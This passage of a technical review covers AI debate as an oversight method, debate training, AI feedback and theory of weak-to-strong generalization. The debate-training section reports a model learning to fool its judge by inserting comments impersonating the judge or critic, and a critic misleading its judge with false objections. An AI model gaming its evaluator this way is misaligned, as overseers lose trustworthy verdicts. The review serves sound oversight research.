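The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally and so penalises judges who approve everything. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
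| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant |

These gains are harder to dismiss than earlier ones because the judge had all the information and the consultant was free to be honest. Much of the improvement came from rejecting wrong solutions. Judges' approval rate for them fell by 7 to 10 points in the three successful pairings. On code, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain it. The researchers have not yet run that control on the logic puzzles.

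The drop from 14.0 to 7.3 points for one pairing shows how much the baseline's prompt matters. Debate scored about the same with either prompt, but consultancy did better with the simpler one.

Answer-only judging helps to explain why only three of the five pairings succeeded. In those three, the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge was on its own. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, so the critic could add little. Those two judges also relied less on their own checking once a critic was involved. For the gpt-oss judge, the share of correct verdicts that rested on its own checking fell from 67–82% in the two consultancy formats to 16–31% in the two debate formats. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions for success as a hypothesis.

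When debate worked, the judge's macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's own, so using the critic's verdicts directly would have produced labels of about the same quality. This accuracy result shows that the judge picked up the critic's knowledge, but not that it added any. The judge would be useful if the critic sometimes lied, but these experiments don't test that. Further rounds of argument after the first critique made no measurable difference.

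### Training with debate

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (August 2026) tested it as one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model writes a solution and the judge's verdict is the reward. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which gets a higher reward when the judge rejects the solution. A third run replaces the judge with a program that checks the final answer.

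Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% for debate and 77.3% with the answer checker. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the baseline and the checker:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

This baseline is a demanding starting point because it already includes training on the judge's verdicts. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the problems. Measured from that score, as PGR would be, debate recovered 76% of the gap and the baseline recovered 56%, so most of debate's apparent recovery on that scale did not require a critic.

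Debate's larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model learned to fool its judge. It inserted comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in nearly every solution. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This advantage is larger than the 2-point difference between peaks, because a team without gold labels couldn't tell when to stop training the baseline.

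Debate used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline's, and only about half of each debate batch trained the model to solve problems, which complicates the comparison. Slower training alone might delay the point at which a model learns to fool its judge, so a baseline at the lower rate would be a useful control. The main comparison also has no run with random rewards, or with rewards for matching the model's own most common answer. The Qwen experiments showed that such rewards can raise mathematics scores considerably, so these runs would show how much of the improvement over the untrained model came from the judge's verdicts. They couldn't explain debate's lead over the baseline.

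The result also depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to fooling the judge by default. They contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

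### AI feedback and the teacher's strength

The baseline in that study is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Chatbot developers often use this method in two stages. The model first learns to imitate a teacher model's answers, then trains on a critic model's preferences between pairs of answers. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open projects used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the much stronger GPT-4 as the critic. The second stage might therefore help only because the critic is a better model than the teacher.

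The experiment used several open pretrained models and the same instructions throughout. The feedback runs used 10% of the instructions for imitation and 90% for feedback. The control trained the model to imitate the strong model's answers to all the instructions, with no feedback. The score was the share of 805 test instructions on which an AI evaluator preferred the model's answer to an older OpenAI model's.

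When GPT-3.5 was the teacher in the first stage, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude could raise this share by more than 10 points. But imitating the stronger model directly did as well or better for every pretrained model tested. When the strong model was both teacher and critic, the feedback stage added little or nothing. The researchers attribute the original gains "virtually entirely" to the use of a weaker teacher in the first stage.

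The evaluation favoured feedback in one respect. The evaluator was the same model as the critic and used the same prompt, so feedback trained the models for almost exactly this test. But a GPT-4 evaluator may also prefer models that have learned to write like GPT-4, which would help the control.

The benefit of feedback also varied by model. Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback than the others, even after a GPT-3.5 first stage. To find out whether its poor training examples were responsible, the researchers swapped the preference data of two models:

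| Model trained | Preferences over Llama 7B's answers | Preferences over Mistral 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the data moved the scores by 2.6 points, while changing the model moved them by 23.5. The final score depended mostly on what the model could already do before training, as in many of the experiments with weak labels.

Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback of this kind. They note that gains from human feedback are well documented, and suggest that people often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. A strong AI model can write excellent answers itself, so asking it only for preferences may waste that ability. They also expect feedback to work better when the pairs include answers as good as the teacher's. In their toy simulation, the student's typical answers ranked near the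 40th percentile and the teacher's near the 80th, so preferences between the student's own answers seldom involved one good enough to help it catch up with the teacher.

Their control needs a teacher stronger than the student, which weak supervision by definition lacks. The equivalent in the August 2026 study would be to finetune the student on the judge's own solutions, which is ordinary weak-to-strong training with a supervisor that is right on 66.7% of the problems. If the student reached 72.6% that way, the judge's verdicts would have added nothing to peak accuracy that its solutions could not.

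## When do weak labels add information the strong model lacks?

Weak labels add information when the strong student can't otherwise determine which of its concepts a task calls for, or when the weak supervisor can provide correct answers that the student can't. Identifying a concept can take as little as one bit, while filling in missing knowledge may take thousands of bits. Either kind of information can produce a real gain that a label-free control does not.

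### Choosing between concepts the model already has

Suppose a model's activations cleanly separate true statements from false ones, but the model can't tell which group is which. CCS leaves the same question open. Although the model has all the knowledge the task needs, it will get every statement right or every statement wrong, with equal probability.

A supervisor that is right on only 55% of statements can settle the choice. Each label is a vote for A or for its opposite, and the correct side gets 55% of the votes on average. If the supervisor's errors are independent, the correct side wins with 99% probability once the number of labels reaches

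$$n \approx \left(\frac{2.33\,\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 540$$

Here 0.05 is the supervisor's advantage over guessing, the square root is the standard deviation of a single vote, and 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that leaves a 1% chance of the wrong result. With a supervisor that is right only 55% of the time, the student's average accuracy rises from 50% to 99%, a PGR of 0.98. But the 540 labels provide only one bit of information, because they decide between two equally likely options.

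The cost rises slowly with the number of options. Suppose the student has 1,024 candidate concepts, any two of which agree on half of all questions. Picking the right one takes ten bits, but only about seven times as many labels:

| Choice, settled with 99% confidence | Labels right 55% of the time | Labels right 70% of the time | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or its opposite | 540 | 30 | 1 |
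| One of 1,024 concepts | 3,600 | 220 | 17 |

The last column shows why a control with a few gold labels is important here. Thousands of weak labels are unnecessary if someone can supply 17 gold labels or describe the concept in a prompt, but they are useful when nobody can do either.

Weak labels could also correct a label-free method that has found a feature more salient than the truth, such as a professor's opinion. If the opinion matches the truth on half the questions, only labels on the other half help distinguish the two, so the vote needs about 1,080 labels instead of 540.

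### When the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern

The 540-label calculation fails if errors tend to occur together. Suppose the questions come from a few topics, and the supervisor's errors have a correlation of just 0.01 with one another. The standard formula for the number of independent labels that $n$ correlated ones are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, the 540 labels carry about as much information as 85 independent ones, and the vote is correct only about 82% of the time. Collecting more labels hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed 100, and even at that limit the vote would be correct about 84% of the time.

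A more serious problem arises if the student also has a concept that matches the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose this concept, B, is "sounds plausible", and the supervisor judges statements by how plausible they sound. B then fits every label, while the truth fits only 55% of them. Ten labels are enough to favour B over the truth by about 1,000 to one, and every further label makes the student more confident in the wrong concept.

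Real weak models are closer to this case than to a noisy vote. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that a weak model's label is a fixed function of the question, so no random process corrupts it. Their theory relies on how the weak model labels similar questions instead of assuming independent errors. Suppose a review has the wrong weak label, but most of its close paraphrases have the right one. A student that treats paraphrases alike can't copy the mistake without also getting many correctly labelled reviews wrong, so training on the weak labels pushes it towards the correct label.

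Whether weak labels add information depends on the student as much as on the labels. In one example, two rules supply the weak labels, marking reviews that contain "incredible" as positive and reviews that contain "horrible" as negative. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on those two words. It then learns nothing beyond the rules and has to guess on reviews that contain neither word. A linear probe on a pretrained sentence model, trained on the same labels, outperforms the rules on the reviews they cover and does reasonably well on the rest.

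Adding supervisors doesn't necessarily expose an error they all share. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that respond linearly to their labels, such as a linear probe with fixed settings. They prove that disagreements between supervisors reveal only the errors that differ. The labels alone can't distinguish an error shared by all the supervisors from a difference of the same size in the truth.

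In one example, the same questions and the same labels from two supervisors are consistent with two possible ground truths. Under one, a student of the first supervisor has an average squared error of 4.25, worse than the supervisor's 3.25. Under the other, the student's error is 8.25, better than the supervisor's 11.25. Unlimited unlabelled data can't show which ground truth is correct, but gold labels can. The number of gold labels needed to choose between supervisors depends on how many differences between their students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

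A supervisor's accuracy can be a poor guide to its value, because a student inherits the errors that its own features can express and filters out the others. Li and Cai construct two cases. The supervisor has an average squared error of 5 in both cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

### What the supervisor knows and the student doesn't

A weak supervisor may also be right where the strong student is wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* looked for this complementary knowledge in 12 pairs of open models, with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. It used 15 of the language tasks from OpenAI's original study and trained the students with the auxiliary confidence loss.

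Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the paper adjusts for this in its measure of similarity:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models would choose the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would do so if they were just as accurate but made unrelated mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, $\kappa_p$ is 0.5.

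Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Adjusting for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student weakened the correlation to −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the remaining variation. One possible reason is that the supervisor and student have complementary knowledge. Another is that a student that has not yet learned what a task requires will differ from its supervisor and may improve after almost any finetuning. Training on shuffled labels would show how much of the gain depends on the supervisor's labels.

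The average accuracies give a better idea of how much the students learned from what only their supervisors knew:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on gold labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor or gold-trained student correct | 89.2% |

PGR is 0.46 from these averages, but the share recovered is 0.66 when measured from the student's own starting score. The last row is the paper's proposed new ceiling, since a student could in principle combine both models' knowledge. It is only 2.9 points above the old ceiling, so the supervisor alone was right on about 2.9% of questions.

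Students trained on weak labels got 42.2% of those questions right, which adds about 1.2 points to their overall accuracy. They got 71.9% right on the questions that only the gold-trained model answered correctly, which adds about 7.2 points. Even if we attribute every right answer in the smaller group to the supervisor, elicitation accounts for far more of the students' success where the two models disagreed.

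The paper overstates its case when it argues that the 42.2% "can only be due to complementary knowledge transfer". Guessing would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, and the student may have known some of the answers before training. Another copy of the strong model, trained on gold labels with a different random seed, would probably also get some of them right, and counting how many would be an easy control.

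There is some evidence that students absorb the supervisor's knowledge without learning to apply it widely. On the training questions, students were about as accurate when only the supervisor was right as when only the gold-trained model was right. On new questions, they more often gave the answers they would have given before weak supervision.

As models improve, AI supervisors may also have less knowledge that the strong model lacks. The researchers compared 130 models on two difficult benchmarks, leaving out pairs from the same developer, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity can also distort the labels, because AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5 7B to be right on 71% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B on 67%, although Llama was 10 points more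 accurate on a multiple-choice version. Training a student on such verdicts would reward it for sharing its judge's mistakes.

### When labels close to guessing are enough

The theoretical case for weak labels is stronger than the experimental one. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) prove that labels barely better than random guesses can train a nearly perfect student, even though the errors follow a fixed pattern that the student could copy.

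In one theoretical model, a weak linear classifier learns from $n$ gold labels and then labels a much larger set of questions. The strong student is a linear classifier with so many features that it can fit all the weak labels exactly, including the mistakes. This overfitting is benign if the mistakes are spread over so many directions that they hardly affect the student's answers to new questions.

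The proof assumes that the features follow a Gaussian distribution and vary more along a small set of favoured directions, one of which determines the right answer. The strong model's features emphasise that direction more than the weak model's do. The student's accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(\lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is the amount of the true signal that survives training, divided by the contamination from all the other directions. An accuracy of 55% corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.16, and 99% to about 32. As the problem grows, the supervisor's $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero. The student's grows without limit if it has enough weak labels, and shrinks towards zero if it doesn't.

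In part of the range that the proof covers, three natural controls fail. Principal component analysis can't find the favoured directions from the unlabelled questions. The strong model does no better than guessing when it trains directly on the $n$ gold labels, and it can't improve by labelling questions for itself. Training on the weak labels still works, although they come from the same $n$ gold labels, because the weak model extracts a faint signal from those gold labels that the strong model can amplify.

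Even where these methods fail, another method might succeed with the same gold labels. For linear students with Gaussian data, Li and Cai prove that combining weak supervisors with gold labels can beat every procedure that uses the gold labels alone. This requires the gold labels to be few relative to the complexity of the task, and the best combination of supervisors to capture most of the true signal.

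Success in Wu and Sahai's model also depends on which wrong directions the supervisor follows. They expect the student to imitate its supervisor if one of those directions is fairly prominent in the student's features, or if weak labels far outnumber features. More labels could therefore eventually do harm. In practice, accuracy doesn't jump from guessing to perfection as it does in the proof. One reason they give is that the true answer on a real task seldom depends on a single favoured direction.

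### What pretraining has to supply

Yao and colleagues analyze a student without useful pretraining. In their model, each answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space, and learning means finding that direction. They assume that the concept is hard to detect when the student starts far from the right direction, and that the number of training examples is proportional to the number of dimensions, $d$. A student that starts from a random point has a correlation of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with the right direction, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. It therefore learns essentially nothing even from gold labels, and the weak supervisor outperforms the strong ceiling.

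The result changes if pretraining has already brought the student close to the right direction. Yao and colleagues prove that in this region

$$\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}}(w),\, w - v_* \rangle \;\ge\; \mu\,\|w - v_*\|^2 - \phi\,\|w - v_*\|$$

where $w$ is the student's current direction and $v_*$ is the right one. The left side measures how strongly training on weak labels pulls the student towards $v_*$. The constant $\mu$ describes the pull that gold labels would exert, and $\phi$ limits the supervisor's bias. The pull is certain to be positive while the student's distance from $v_*$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$. Closer than that, the bias can cancel it out. The student therefore improves at first and then levels off, at a point that depends on how biased its supervisor is.

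The proof guarantees this only within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction for the three functions the researchers examined, though in simulations it held up to about 50 degrees. They also tested hundreds of checkpoints from two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early in pretraining, students failed to surpass their supervisors. The ability to do so then emerged fairly abruptly, and it correlated with how clearly the models represented concepts as linear directions. Random rewards also began to help OLMo-2 only after enough pretraining, so researchers would need a label-free run at each checkpoint to show whether the weak labels themselves had become more useful.

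The proof by Awano and Suzuki gives the clearest account of what the labels might supply at that stage, which is the right direction $\theta$ within the $s$-dimensional subspace that the student already knows. The weak model has learned this direction at considerable cost. If the supervisor's errors are small enough, the student's learned direction $\hat{w}$ satisfies

$$\theta^\top \hat{w} \ge 1 - \tilde{\varepsilon} \quad \text{after about } s^{3/2} \text{ examples}$$

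for an error $\tilde{\varepsilon}$ of about $1/\sqrt{s}$. With $s = 100$ and 10,000 dimensions in total, that is roughly 1,000 examples, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. A learner that didn't know the subspace would need at least about 10,000. In this model the labels provide information that the student lacks, but pretraining makes the information cheap to absorb.

The same paper proves that the student keeps its knowledge of other tasks, while standard finetuning can destroy knowledge of tasks similar to the target. But the two methods differ in more than whether the labels are weak or gold. The weak-to-strong student trains on transformed labels for questions concentrated in the relevant subspace, whereas standard finetuning uses untransformed labels for questions from the whole space. Gold labels with the same questions and transformation might preserve the student's other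 knowledge just as well.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

When weak labels only elicit a concept the strong model already has, the model learns nearly everything from the first few correct labels, which show it which concept to use. More data should help for longer when the labels teach knowledge the model lacks, because it keeps learning from examples that cover new parts of the task.

Excess description length (EDL), the measure in bits introduced earlier, can show this difference. Donoway and colleagues explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same training questions. Only Alice has the labels. She sends them one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, so a label that the model expects takes few bits and a surprising one takes many. After each label, both copies train on it and remain identical. The total number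 of bits she sends is the first term of the formula:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\ell$ is the model's loss on label $y_i$ for question $x_i$ before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on new examples.

The choice between A and its opposite makes a simple case of elicitation. The first gold label costs one bit and the rest cost nothing, so EDL is one bit for any number of examples. For teaching, take Donoway and colleagues' toy task with 100 equally common concepts, and suppose that learning a concept saves one bit on every question about it. With $u = n/100$, the average EDL per example is

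$$\frac{\text{EDL}}{n} = \frac{1 - (1+u)\,e^{-u}}{u}$$

| Gold labels | Elicitation: total bits | Elicitation: bits per label | Teaching: total bits | Teaching: bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.050 | 1.8 | 0.088 |
| 179 | 1 | 0.006 | 53 | 0.298 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.100 |

The value per label falls from the start when labels elicit what the strong model already knows. When labels teach the model new concepts, their value rises until it has seen most of those concepts, then falls once further examples become redundant.

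Donoway and colleagues report the same two patterns in Llama and Qwen models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In one experiment, they taught a model a skill such as multiplication in a different notation before measuring EDL on the target task. The pattern changed from teaching to elicitation, and the model needed roughly 10 to 100 times less information. This is good evidence that EDL depends on what a model already knows. *Bits That Count* found distinct patterns for elicitation and teaching across several model families, on tasks that also included reading comprehension and science questions.

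Weak labels make the patterns harder to interpret. When an ideal learner chooses between A and its opposite using labels that are right 55% of the time, each label provides very little information. EDL per label therefore rises over the first couple of hundred labels before falling, much as in the teaching case. Total EDL is more informative because it never exceeds one bit.

If the test labels come from the same weak supervisor as the training labels, EDL counts anything that helps predict that supervisor, including its systematic mistakes. A student that learned concept B would have a positive EDL without any gain in accuracy, so its score on gold labels still matters.

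A model's loss can fall without its reasoning improving, even when the training data is good. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that 29 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 brought out substantial reasoning ability in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse, although their validation loss fell. The smaller models seem to have learned to predict the text of the solutions without learning to solve the problems.

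Another clue is how many parameters must be trained to produce a gain. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully finetuned one. The share recovered followed a logistic curve as the number of trained parameters grew, which the paper proposes as a possible way to distinguish elicitation from teaching. A weak-to-strong study could limit the student's trainable parameters in the same way and measure how much of its gain remains.

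A more direct test would compare how quickly the student learns from weak and gold labels. Slow improvement with weak labels is ambiguous, because the student may be learning many facts or averaging out noise. Choosing between A and its opposite takes 540 labels at 55% accuracy but only one gold label. Learning 100 unrelated yes-or-no facts takes about 520 gold labels, but about 54,000 labels at 55% accuracy, because each fact needs its own majority vote. If the student reaches its final score after a handful of gold labels, the weak labels mostly specified the task. If it needs hundreds or thousands of gold labels, it probably has something to learn, and it can learn this from the weak labels only where the supervisor is right more often than wrong.
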